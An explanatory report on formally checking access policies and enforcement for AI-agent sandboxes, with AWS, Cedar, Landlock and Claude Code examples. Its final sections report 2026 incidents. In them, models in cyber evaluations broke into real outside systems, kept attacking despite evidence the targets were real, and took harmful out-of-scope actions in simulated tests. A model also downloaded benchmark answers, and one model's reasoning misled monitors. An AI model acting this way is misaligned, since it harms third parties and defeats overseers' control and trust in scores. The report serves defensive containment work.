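Amazon uses the tool to find every identity that can reach certain stores of sensitive data. Another internal tool checks proposed changes to organization-wide limits for access that should never exist and for access that applications would lose. In a sample of one million requests, the median answer took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349. On 3,819 requests from the security tool, the service gave the same results as an older method that merged the policies by hand, but took about 100 milliseconds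 longer on average. Barnett and colleagues report that the service handles about two million requests a week. It was internal to AWS when they wrote, and they were building versions for customers.

### When nobody has written the limit

Many cloud customers have never written down a limit Q. For them, AWS can either summarize what a policy allows and let a person judge the summary, or compare the policy with a standard definition of "public".

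#### Summarizing who has access

Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, replace the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". The answer is a short list of findings, each of which describes a group of requests. Their example policy has three statements about the network a request comes from and the organization that sends it:

- Allow requests from network vpc-a or vpc-b.
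- Allow requests from organization o-2.
- Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from organization o-1.

The policy names two networks and two organizations. Adding "any other" to each gives nine combinations:

| Network | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

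A list of the five allowed combinations would be correct, but real policies have more fields, and such lists soon become too long to review. The method, called stratified abstraction, therefore starts with the broadest description, "any network, any organization". It uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that fits this description and no narrower one, which here means a request from a network and an organization that the policy does not name. The policy denies those requests, so the method splits the description into four narrower ones, each fixing one network or one organization.

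For "vpc-a, any organization", the policy does allow a request from an unnamed organization, so the description becomes a finding. So does "any network, organization o-2". The other two descriptions fail the test, and splitting them leaves one combination to check, vpc-b with o-1. After six questions instead of nine, the result is three findings:

- The request comes from vpc-a.
- The request comes from organization o-2.
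- The request comes from vpc-b and organization o-1.

Every allowed request fits at least one finding, so a reviewer who accepts all three has accepted everything the policy allows, and has in effect written Q after the fact. The findings can overstate access slightly. For example, the one for o-2 also covers requests from vpc-b, which the policy denies.

The method runs in IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019. The service repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes, and users can archive findings that describe intended access. Backes and colleagues tested the method on the 165 policies with at least 10 possible findings in a random sample of 1,387 policies in use. For 64% of the 165, the summary contained at most a fifth of the possible findings. Each finding took less than 430 milliseconds to produce, except in one policy, where the average was about 2.3 seconds.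 The method depends on people recognizing which findings describe unintended access, but Backes and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

#### A standard definition of "public"

Some access is almost never intended, so AWS can supply the limit itself. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains how AWS defines a public policy. A policy may grant access to specific trusted entities, such as an account number or a private network, but it is public if it also allows requests from outside this small set.

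Internet addresses don't fit this definition well. A large company may own 16 million of them and trust them all, but a policy could also list enough ranges of that size to cover the whole internet. After talking with customers, AWS set the threshold at 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses, the size of the largest block that a single organization owns. A policy that accepts requests from more addresses than this counts as public.

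Zelkova then has to count addresses, which ordinary SMT solvers cannot do quickly. D'Antoni and colleagues use the fact that a policy treats many addresses identically. Their example allows a user called Alice from 14.0.0.0/7 and a user called Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, and denies everyone from 14.0.0.0/8. AWS assigns account numbers but not user names, so the names do not count as trusted entities. The ranges divide the relevant addresses into three groups:

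| Addresses | Number | Can any request succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0 to 14.255.255.255 | 16,777,216 | No, because of the denial |
| 15.0.0.0 to 15.255.255.255 | 16,777,216 | Yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0 to 21.255.255.255 | 33,554,432 | Yes, from Bob |

The solver tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups that pass. The total is 50,331,648, three times the threshold, so the policy is public.

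D'Antoni and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 700,000 policies that contained addresses. With a 3-second limit, the better version failed to answer for only 7 of them, and the average time was 8 milliseconds. AWS uses the check in Block Public Access, which in some services prevents customers from attaching a public policy. Other services only report that a policy is public. In July 2024, AWS added a check for public access to the custom policy checks in IAM Access Analyzer.

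A policy can pass this check and still be much too wide for an agent. Suppose an operator wants to accept requests from the sandbox's 256 addresses, 203.0.113.0/24, but writes 203.0.0.0/8. The policy accepts 65,536 times as many addresses as intended, but it is not public under AWS's definition because a /8 range only meets the threshold and the definition requires exceeding it. The role in the Capital One breach probably would not have counted as public either, since it belonged to the bank's own account. To find such grants, the operator has to write a narrower Q.

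### Cedar and the tools of AI agents

The same check works for Cedar, whose designers restricted the language partly to make it possible. Torlak describes SymCert, a framework for building Cedar analyses, and five analyses that AWS uses:

- whether a set of policies denies every request
- whether it allows every request
- whether one set allows everything another does
- whether two sets allow the same requests
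- whether two sets have no allowed request in common

The third compares P with Q. Torlak used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove all five sound and complete. If an analysis reports a violation, it also produces a concrete request that Cedar would decide in the way reported. Torlak says the work on the proofs uncovered subtle bugs in the translation from policies to formulas. The proofs do not cover the SMT solver, so users still have to trust it.

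Torlak ran a demonstration tool on the eight sample applications that Cedar's developers publish. For each application, the median question took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight, namely policies that duplicated others or had no effect because another policy already covered them. Such mistakes can confuse someone who edits the policies later, but they don't grant excess access.

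#### What AgentCore checks

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the service that applies Cedar policies to agents' tool calls, runs Cedar Analysis at two points. According to AWS, an administrator can describe the rules in English and have a language model write the Cedar policies. AgentCore validates these against the tool descriptions, and the Cedar Analysis solver checks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyzes the whole set for conflicts and redundancy.

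One of AWS's example policies permits a bulk discount if the order quantity is at least 100, or is less than 100, or the customer has platinum status. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so together the conditions restrict nothing. By default, the service refuses to create a policy if the analysis finds a problem. A setting called IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS, which AWS describes as useful for testing, overrides this refusal.

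AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that these checks identify "overly permissive" policies. In AWS's example this means a policy that allows every request for some action, which is a much weaker test than comparison with the operator's specification. Suppose the author of the documentation rule forgets to name the host:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Fetch", resource)
when { context.method == "GET" };
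```

This policy lets the agent fetch pages from any host, but the general checks would not flag it, because it blocks POST requests and its condition can be met. Comparing it with the correct rule would reveal the mistake, since a GET request to a host that rule excludes satisfies P ∧ ¬Q.

Operators can run that comparison with an open-source command-line tool, which AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents as a reference implementation. For each type of request, the tool reports one of the four outcomes in the table above. It is especially useful for checking edits to a policy, because the old version can serve as Q. In an AWS example, a policy for an agent that applies discounts excludes limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the policy more permissive, since an order for 73 limited-edition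 items used to fail and now succeeds.

AWS says that the solver's feedback significantly improves the policies the language model writes, but gives no figures. The published measurements for Cedar cover the speed and correctness of the analysis, not how many mistakes it prevents in agents' policies.

#### Rules about earlier tool calls

At the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. An operator could use it to state the test rule directly, by forbidding network tools once a call in the session has started the tests. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that AgentCore records these calls and evaluates the rules' conditions at each request.

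An operator who uses such rules loses the proof, because Cedar's analysis tools do not support them. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS acknowledges this and made Dogwood a separate language for that reason. An operator who wants to keep the analysis can use the plain Cedar version of the test rule, which relies on the gateway's testsBegun value. The solver can then prove that no network tool works while that value is true, but not that the gateway sets the value correctly.

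### Whether the guarantees are necessary

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker, who had built a simplified version of Zelkova, still recommended such tools but urged caution about their value. The talk also argued that a proof is only as strong as the limit it uses, and that Zelkova's way of comparing two policies makes broad limits hard to write.

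The main objection is that a simpler check might have found most of the same mistakes. AWS's billion calls a day show that the method is fast and reliable enough for routine use, but they don't answer this objection. Backes and colleagues argue that text searches are unsound because they ignore how statements interact, and their message queue example is convincing. But none of the AWS papers discussed here compares a solver with a good text search on the same policies and counts what each one misses.

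Stedi, a company whose software stores and processes customers' data, built its own version of the check with the solver Z3. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a search for roles that could read and write files in customers' accounts. The search found the three expected roles and an unexpected one that could read every file but not write any. The tool was useful, but the unexpected role had the permission s3:Get* on all resources, so a text search for wildcards would probably have found it too.

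Stedi's version was also less predictable than AWS's. On 1,000 generated policies, the median check took 58 milliseconds, but some took more than 10 seconds. A small company may reasonably decide that maintaining such a tool is not worth the effort. That argument is weaker for AWS customers, who can use Access Analyzer or Cedar's open-source tools without building a solver.

If an agent's policy has one Allow statement that names one bucket, a careful reader can check it by eye. Proof becomes more valuable when denials overlap with grants, conditions test keys that may be absent, or several people edit the same policies.

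The talk's points about specifications are harder to answer. Whoever wrote the university's limit, for example, had to remember to allow every action that the rule did not concern. Access Analyzer and the definition of "public" spare users this work, but a person must judge Access Analyzer's findings, and the definition of "public" is too loose a limit for most agents.

### What a proof leaves open

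A proof that P is no wider than Q does not show that Q is right. If the operator had copied the faulty wildcard from P into Q, the solver would still have proved that P was no wider than Q, and the agent could still have read the backup bucket. The same happens if Q excludes only file names that end in .env and a password is in settings.json. It helps if someone other than the policy's author writes Q, working from the containment specification rather than from P.

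The proof also covers only what the formula includes. Jeon and colleagues left out conditions and the policies attached to resources, so their tool could miss access granted by a bucket's own policy. An analysis of IAM does not cover the agent's own disk, and an analysis of AgentCore policies does not cover commands that bypass the gateway. Cedar's proofs assume the application supplies data on every object the policies refer to. Without it, Cedar may skip a forbid policy.

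Even when the limit and the formula are both correct, the running system may not apply the policy. AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode records what a policy would have decided without blocking anything, and the solver's result is the same whether or not this mode is on. AWS limits the history of a Dogwood rule to one session, so if the agent's application starts a new session after the tests begin, the history is empty and the test rule no longer applies. Dogwood's rules also do not control requests between a gateway and an AgentCore-hosted target in another account or Region.

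## Checking that the enforcement matches the policy

A policy that has passed a solver's check can still fail to contain an agent if the enforcement point ignores it or interprets it incorrectly. Finding these failures requires inspecting the installed policy, testing the enforcement code against its specification, or trying forbidden actions inside the running sandbox.

### Policies as installed

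The policy a kernel enforces is often a compiled version of what somebody wrote, and the written version may not be public. Apple ships the sandbox profiles for iOS, its phone operating system, as compiled graphs. Deshotels, Deaconescu and colleagues (2016), in *SandScout*, extracted the 117 profiles in iOS 9.0.2 and analyzed the largest, which confined every third-party app. Apple has changed iOS since then, but the method still applies to any compiled policy:

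1. A decompiler turned each graph back into readable rules. Every test in the graph, such as "the path is inside this directory", leads one way if it matches and another if it does not, until the route ends in "allow" or "deny".
2. A compiler rewrote the rules as facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each fact lists a set of conditions that together permit an operation.
3. Queries searched for facts that broke a stated security requirement.
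4. A test app tried the resulting operations on a real phone.

In this form, the secrets rule would be a single fact that permits reading if the path is inside the repository and does not end in .env. A query could then look for any fact that permits reading inside the repository without excluding paths that end in .env.

The shared app profile produced 1,520 facts, which Deshotels and colleagues checked against three requirements:

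| Requirement | Facts that broke it | Facts that led to a significant flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Only apps with system privileges may have full write access to system files | 10 | 10 |
| Reading system files in the user's data area requires a special permission | 39 | 3 |
| Apps may not both read and write the same system file without a special permission | 20 | 8 |

Some of the other matches were harmless because the file did not exist or held nothing sensitive. The queries cut the facts to review from 1,520 to a few dozen, but a person still had to judge them. The flaws fell into seven classes. One flaw in the profile let any app read the user's recent map searches. Apple planned to fix most of the flaws in iOS 10.

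One flaw may have come from a limit on what the profile language can express. Deshotels and colleagues knew of no condition in the language that could stop an app from checking whether a particular file exists, and suggested that Apple might have to extend it.

In two cases, the phone allowed more than the decompiled profile did. One rule seemed to permit writing only to files whose names matched a pattern, but the phone accepted any name in that directory. Another seemed to permit reading only a directory's metadata, such as its size and dates, but the phone also allowed reading its contents. The phone was jailbroken, with some of Apple's restrictions removed. A second device, with a newer version of iOS and no jailbreak, allowed neither action. Deshotels and colleagues suspected that the jailbreak or an error in their decompiler caused the discrepancies. Analyzing the profile alone would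 have missed them.

Their queries covered only file access and could not determine whether two regular expressions matched any of the same paths.

#### SELinux and container profiles

SELinux, an access control system for Linux, labels processes and files and permits only the combinations its policy lists. Even the simplified policy individual users get by default has nearly 40,000 lines of rules, according to *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026). Administrators can search such a policy with SETools, but they have to know what to search for. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that proof-based tools translate the policy into logic and then into a mathematical model before they give a result. An error in either translation could make the result wrong for the installed policy.

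A container's seccomp profile is much shorter, and an operator can count the system calls it permits. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) found that the default profile in Docker 29.5.2 allows 361 system calls unconditionally and names 426 in total, including those whose permission depends on privileges, the kernel version or the processor.

Other tools remove system calls that a program does not need. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) reports that Confine, which analyzes program code, disabled more than 145 system calls across 150 Docker images. SPEAKER separates the calls a container needs at startup from those it needs later, and removes more than half of the calls for data store containers.

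These tools compare a profile with the program's needs, not with a containment specification. That works for a database, which does much the same thing every day, but an agent may run programs that nobody anticipated. *BEACON* (2025) describes a similar problem with profiles built from recorded runs, which omit system calls that occur only in environments nobody tried. Starting the same container with different Docker options can require additional calls, and the container may fail at startup if the profile blocks them. That failure is visible, but an overly broad permission can go unnoticed. For example, permission to create sockets can include raw sockets, which let a program construct its own network packets.

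### Cedar's model and its production code

Even when the right policy is installed, the code that evaluates it may contain mistakes. *How We Built Cedar* explains how the language's developers look for them. They wrote the main components twice, first as a simple model in Lean and then as fast production code in Rust. The model has about 1,700 lines, and the production code has nearly 16,000, including a parser that has no counterpart in the model.

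The developers proved several properties of the model:

- Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy applies, or if no permit policy does.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, do not affect the decision.
- To save time, Cedar can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request, and this gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error.
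- Every function eventually finishes.

The proof about relevant policies matters because leaving out a forbid policy could grant access that should be denied. With the proof, users can safely evaluate only the relevant policies, which made authorization 10 to 18 times as fast on average in tests by Cutler and colleagues.

Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

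#### Comparing the two versions

The proofs concern the model, but applications run the Rust code. So the developers use differential random testing, in which a program generates policies, data and requests, gives them to both versions and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most generate millions of inputs.

Purely random inputs would be of little use because most policies would refer to things that do not exist. One generator avoids this by creating a schema first, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that use the data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", which hardly tests the evaluator. A newer generator reduced this share to 9.7%.

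For code without a model, the developers test general properties instead. For example, if they print a policy as text and parse it again, the result should be the original policy. Together, the two kinds of testing found 21 bugs:

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Production authorizer gives the same result as the model | 6 |
| Production validator gives the same result as the model | 4 |
| Printing and parsing a policy leaves it unchanged | 6 |
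| Formatting a policy leaves it unchanged | 2 |
| Validated policies cause no type errors | 3 |

Several of the disagreements concerned network addresses. The production code accepted octal (base 8) numbers in IPv4 addresses, while the model rejected them. In octal, 010 means 8, so an author who wrote 010 to mean 10 could have named the wrong network. In another case, the model wrongly rejected the valid IPv6 address "::". The developers eventually wrote their own address parser to replace the external package.

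#### What the tests missed

The developers also list nine bugs that their tests missed, all since fixed. Some involved malformed policies, which the generators did not produce, or functions that no test called. The most serious for containment was an error in the production evaluator's `in` operator, which checks whether something belongs to a group. The careful Cedar version of the test rule uses this operator to identify network tools. If the operator wrongly returned false for a network tool, the rule would not block it.

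Comparing the two versions also cannot reveal a mistake that both share, or one in the application around Cedar. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a system that adds annotations to Cedar policies to control which data fields an agent receives from a tool. Cedar's analysis does not cover these annotations, so it can find two policies equivalent when they permit the same tool calls but reveal different fields. A proof about the annotations would need a formal account of what they mean and an argument that the running code follows it. The paper leaves this to future work.

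### Checks inside a running sandbox

Trying a forbidden action from inside the sandbox tests the policy, its translation and the enforcement point together. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes such a self-test, in which the user asks Claude to run several commands. One of them tries to create a file called sandbox-probe in the home directory. If the file appears even though the settings do not make that directory writable, the user should check that the sandbox is on and that the programs it depends on are installed.

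An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* page had no such test and advised users only to check that the sandbox did not block legitimate work.

The test command has to run the same way as the agent's own commands. Commands that the user types at Claude Code's "!" prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they do not test it, but they are useful for comparison. If a command succeeds there but fails when Claude runs it, the sandbox is the likely cause. If it fails in both places, the cause may be ordinary file permissions. If Claude offers to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, the user should decline.

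*Verification checks*, the documentation of a third-party sandbox for Claude, classifies each attempt as blocked, escaped or inconclusive. An attempt counts as blocked only if it fails in the way the sandbox should make it fail.

#### Probes for the example specification

An operator could test the four example rules with pairs of permitted and forbidden actions:

| Rule | Should succeed | Should fail |
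|---|---|---|
| Secrets rule | Read an ordinary file in config | Read a .env file that existed at launch, and one added later |
| Workspace rule | Write a file in the workspace | Write a file elsewhere, or change its permissions |
| Documentation rule | Send a GET request to the documentation host | Send it a POST request, or send a GET request to another host |
| Test rule | Send a GET request before the tests | Send the same request after they begin |

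Codex on Linux would block the first .env file but not the second. Both files should contain invented values, because a failed test would show any real secret to the model. Anthropic's suggested test for masked credentials, in which Claude prints the credential file, carries the same risk. If the mask has failed, the output contains the real credential.

A probe tests only one action, through one tool, at one moment. A blocked write to the home directory does not show that the network rules work. Likewise, a shell command could fail to open a secret file that Claude Code's built-in Read tool can still open, because the sandbox's `denyRead` setting does not apply to that tool.

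#### Reports from Sandlock and Landlock

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to require at least version 6 of Landlock's interface. Sandlock's `check` command reports which Sandlock features a machine supports. This can warn an operator about a missing feature, but it does not show whether a particular policy uses a feature correctly.

After a program restricts itself using Landlock's Rust library, the library returns a *RulesetStatus* of FullyEnforced, PartiallyEnforced or NotEnforced. By default, the library silently skips any feature that the kernel does not support. If the kernel supports only some of the requested features, the status is PartiallyEnforced.

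Suppose a launcher requests file and TCP restrictions on a kernel with version 3 of the Landlock interface, which cannot control TCP. Only the file restrictions take effect, and the library returns PartiallyEnforced without identifying what is missing. According to Landlock's *RestrictionStatus*, the result also describes the kernel's Landlock support, so the operator can work out that TCP is unrestricted.

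FullyEnforced means only that the kernel enforces everything the program requested. Release 0.4.5 of the library supports interface versions up to 7, while Linux 7.2 has version 10, which added control over UDP. On that kernel, a program that requests every restriction the library offers gets FullyEnforced, but UDP stays open. The library reports the kernel's newer version in a separate field but does not use it. A ruleset can also be FullyEnforced if it mistakenly grants access to the whole disk, or if it comes from a launcher that requests no network restrictions when the list of permitted hosts is empty.

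The documentation for Landlock's library recommends that developers test for FullyEnforced on a kernel that supports everything they request. For normal use, it recommends checking only that no error occurred, and optionally telling users that the sandbox is incomplete. This suits applications that can run with whatever protection the machine provides. But an agent's launcher can pass every test on the developer's new kernel and then start without its TCP restrictions on an older server, without raising an error. An operator who depends on those restrictions has to check the enforcement status on each machine and try a forbidden connection there.

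## AI sandboxes that were open when their operators thought them closed

If a launcher requests no network restrictions when the list of permitted hosts is empty, an agent can be online while its operator believes it is offline. Anthropic's sandbox library had this fault in 2025. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had been able to access the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

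### An empty list that opened the network

Claude Code restricts an agent's shell commands with an open-source library called sandbox-runtime. An operator gives the library a list of allowed domains. The library's documentation stated that an empty list meant no network access, so anyone who supplied one had good reason to believe that the agent was offline.

Before version 0.0.16, an empty list of allowed domains left the network completely open. The library counted the list's entries to decide whether it needed a filtering proxy, and used the same result to decide whether to restrict the network at all.

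| Allowed domains | Intended access | Actual access |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Every host | Every host |
| Empty list | No host | Every host |
| docs.example.com | One host | One host |

Removing a host from an allow list should never increase access, but here removing the last one did. If a launcher had enforced the test rule by restarting the agent with an empty list when the tests began, the agent, previously limited to one documentation host, could have reached the whole internet during the tests.

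The sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 26 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. An operator who used an empty list from the start was exposed for 37 days. The GitHub user bendrucker reported the fault, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records. The corrected library decides whether to block the network separately from whether to start a proxy, so it can block the network without one.

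The policy was correct, but the sandbox did not enforce it. An operator could have found the fault by trying to connect to any website from inside the sandbox.

#### The severity score and the missing warning

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-66479. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a listing from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 1.8 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system. GitLab's listing rates it 2.3 under version 3.1. Both scores count as low.

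OpenCVE's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) lists the ratings behind the 1.8 score. Under these ratings, an attacker needs local access and high privileges, and the flaw exposes little confidential information and does no harm to other systems. The ratings fit an agent sandbox poorly because the code that the sandbox should confine already runs on the machine and, with an open network, can send out anything it can read.

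Aonan Guan, a security researcher, complained that Anthropic had assigned the CVE to the library and not to Claude Code, and had not warned Claude Code's users. Guan told SecurityWeek that most of them do not know the library by name. A team with the affected setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and received no notice afterwards. According to Guan, Anthropic answered that the root cause was in the library, which explains the CVE assignment but not the lack of a warning.

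Anthropic's reply to SecurityWeek concerned a different flaw, which Guan found later. The operator had listed permitted hosts, but the proxy could approve a connection to a host outside the list, so it again failed to enforce a correct policy. Guan dates this flaw from 20 October 2025 as well. Anthropic said its own security team had found it and shipped a fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. The exposure lasted about five months. Guan objected that this flaw received no CVE and no mention in the release notes.

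### A sealed test environment with internet access

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests AI models for security risks before their release. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. AI companies run these exercises with some safeguards switched off to measure what the model can do, so the environment has to keep the model's attacks away from real systems.

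Anthropic's prompts for its cybersecurity evaluations told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the machines were connected to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor the other company involved knew this. In three incidents, models gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three outside organizations. In the most serious, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

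#### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. That was a different kind of failure, because the models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability rather than a known route that somebody had left open. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. They involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and 4 of the 6 were directed at the same organization. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

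Anthropic initially dated the earliest incident to April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization, it found runs with internet access that its search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026. At least six months therefore passed between the earliest known incident and its discovery. The environment may have been open before January, since a model can have internet access without using it.

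Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to examine. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

#### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the open connection was hard to notice. Models attacked real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of steps. The logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring software flags much of what the model is supposed to do. Clients also typically expect results from thousands of simulations within two or three days, which leaves Irregular little time.

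In one exercise, Irregular gave the target company a name it believed was fictional, but a little-known real domain had the same name. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one. It now considers a single check insufficient, because someone can register a matching domain after the exercise is written.

Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, all with open internet access. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the matching name, though other scenarios must have had the open connection too.

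The failure probably came from a setting that granted too much access. Irregular writes that "internet access was enabled in the environment", which suggests that a setting permitted the connection rather than that a block failed. It also says that some of its exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. The "no internet" rule was in Anthropic's prompt, which could not stop a connection, and apparently not in the network settings. Neither report includes those settings, so a block may have been set but never taken effect.

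#### OpenAI and Meta

The same environment affected two more of Irregular's clients. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had notified it six days earlier. OpenAI's models had also been told they were offline, and one exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. In a letter questioning Meta's containment and monitoring, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the company's model Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access during a capture-the-flag test and broken into an outside organization's systems. Meta's spokesperson, quoted by Willison, said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's spokesperson traced the case to the issue that Anthropic had disclosed, so the cause was probably the same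 overly broad grant. Less is public about how long Meta's tests were exposed or how the company learned of the exposure.

#### Whether the model can raise the alarm

A model that realizes its sandbox is open could stop and report it. Anthropic's internal research model stopped during one of the July incidents after concluding that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the recorded transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

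Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive to evidence that its environment was real. When Anthropic edited the transcript of the model's incident to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later revised this view, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

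Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. An operator therefore could not rely on even the newer models to respect a boundary that the network did not enforce. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real systems.

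A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it monitors. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly described its environment as simulated, which led the monitors to the same conclusion. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught the behavior. A firewall log isn't affected by the model's mistake because it records the connection regardless of the model's reasoning.

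#### What changed

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual checks of what models do. It also plans to document each exercise's setup with its clients, which addresses the misunderstanding directly.

Anthropic now asks partners that test its models with reduced safeguards to block all outside connections by default, except the one to the service that runs the model. Before an evaluation, partners should have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the exercise can be solved, since a model that cannot reach its intended target often looks for another.

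Partners should now also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations for similar problems and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

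### An allow list that included the answers

Frontier Security, a cybersecurity company, tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3 in an environment built with Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier expected the environment to prevent outside access and had not intentionally enabled internet access.

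The benchmark environment blocked most websites but allowed those on a list intended for installing and updating software packages. According to *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), GitHub was on that list, and the benchmark's solutions were public there. Kimi K3 downloaded the solutions instead of solving the task. It did not attack any outside system.

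Frontier discovered the open route when it saw what the model had done. Neither Paganini nor Ticong reports how long the company had used this configuration. Frontier now recommends denying all network access by default and inspecting a model's commands and network traffic before trusting its score. Otherwise, a high score might reflect a gap in the firewall rather than skill in cybersecurity.

News reports described the model as having broken out of AISI's sandbox. AISI was not involved in the test, and its representative told Insurance Journal (2026) that the problems "result from how they chose to configure the tool". The representative also said that Frontier had provided no evidence for its claims. The two sides disagree about who was responsible, but both accounts are consistent with an overly broad grant, because the sandbox's allowlist included GitHub.

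If the test did not need GitHub, Frontier could have removed it from the list of allowed hosts. If the test did need packages from GitHub, a list of hosts could not have allowed them while blocking the benchmark's solutions, because both were on the same host. Frontier would then have had to either use a proxy that checks URL paths or block GitHub and provide local copies of the packages, a narrower substitute for GitHub access.

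### A network that was open on purpose

AISI reported an incident of its own in the same weeks, but it had opened its sandbox on purpose. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to learn how they might perform in a real attack. Some agents then took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

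According to OpenAI, the agents could use the internet to download tools, but AISI had authorized them to attack only the simulated networks. AISI found 19 events outside this boundary, 2 of them involving OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' instructions did not explain how they could and could not use the internet, which AISI considers a possible cause.

This case comes closest to an expressiveness gap. A network policy cannot state "use the internet to get tools and not to harm anyone" because that rule depends on intent. AISI could have allowed only a list of download sites, but that would have blocked tools the agents found elsewhere, and finding their own tools was part of the test.

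AISI also noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The evaluation started on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's automated reviews had generally covered only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Operators who know that a network is open may watch it more closely, but one comparison is not enough to show this, and AISI's agents may also have produced more conspicuous traffic.

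### What incident reports cannot measure

These cases do not show how often sandboxes fail. Anthropic found that a model broke into a real system in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, but it has not published how many of those runs had an open network. The same 6 break-ins could have happened with 5,000 open runs, a sandbox failure rate of about 3.5%, or with all 141,006 open, a rate of 100%.

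The incidents are also hard to count. Irregular regards the disclosures by its clients as one underlying issue. Treating the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as independent evidence would count the same open environment three times. Anthropic's own count rose from three incidents to four, which together involved seven runs. By 10 August, a tracking site that Paganini mentions listed seven incidents each for Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, and one for Meta.

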